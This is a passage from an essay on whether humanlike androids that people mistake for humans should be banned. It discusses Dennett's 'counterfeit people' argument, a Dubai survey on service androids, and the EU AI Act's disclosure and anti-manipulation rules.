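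The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar case in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, a 2023 essay in The Atlantic, although he was mainly concerned with AI that poses as people online. He compared such systems to counterfeit money and wanted severe penalties for those who make them or pass them on. The comparison is apt because forged notes also harm people who never accept one. Once shopkeepers know that forgeries are common, they doubt genuine notes too. Perfect androids could similarly make people suspicious of human strangers who want to help.

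Some people would welcome such androids. *Public acceptance of cybernetic avatars in the service sector* reports the reasons people in Dubai gave for supporting or opposing ultra-realistic androids in customer service. Of the 663 answers, 505 came from people in favour and 158 from people against, but these figures exclude neutral people, so they don't estimate public opinion. Many of those in favour expected to feel more comfortable talking to something human-like, while others thought that androids suited Dubai's image as a modern city. Supporters of a ban would reply that a dishonest company could exploit this comfort.

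Few current uses require a machine that people mistake for a human, so a ban would do little harm. Theatre and research are two such uses, and a law could exempt both. The roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, for example, has built androids for decades because he wants to understand what it means to be human, according to Robohub. But a ban would not affect Neo, Optimus or a cushion with an anime face, because nobody mistakes these for people. A name, a friendly voice or a pair of large eyes can still lead people to place some trust in them before they have done anything to earn it.

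### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires disclosure rather than imposing a ban. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. Companies must make this clear by the first interaction at the latest, unless it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".

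This duty concerns whether people know that a robot is a machine and doesn't restrict how it looks. A company that sells a visibly mechanical humanoid can probably rely on the exception, but one that sells a perfect android has to make sure people learn that it is a machine, for example by having it introduce itself as one. Such an announcement could make people less cooperative, as it did in some of the repeated games, and it gives them no information about whether the machine's goals are compatible with theirs.

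Two other rules in the Act are more relevant to a robot's appearance. Article 50 also requires disclosure of deepfakes, but the Act defines these as images, audio or video, so the rule might apply to a robot that speaks in a dead husband's voice but probably not to one with his face. Article 5 prohibits manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A charming face alone would not fall under this ban, but a robot designed to charm lonely people out of their savings might.

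Article 50 also has no matching rule for the opposite case, in which a family believes it is dealing with a machine but a remote worker is steering it. Data protection law may require the company to tell the family who can see the video, which they could not learn by looking at the robot.
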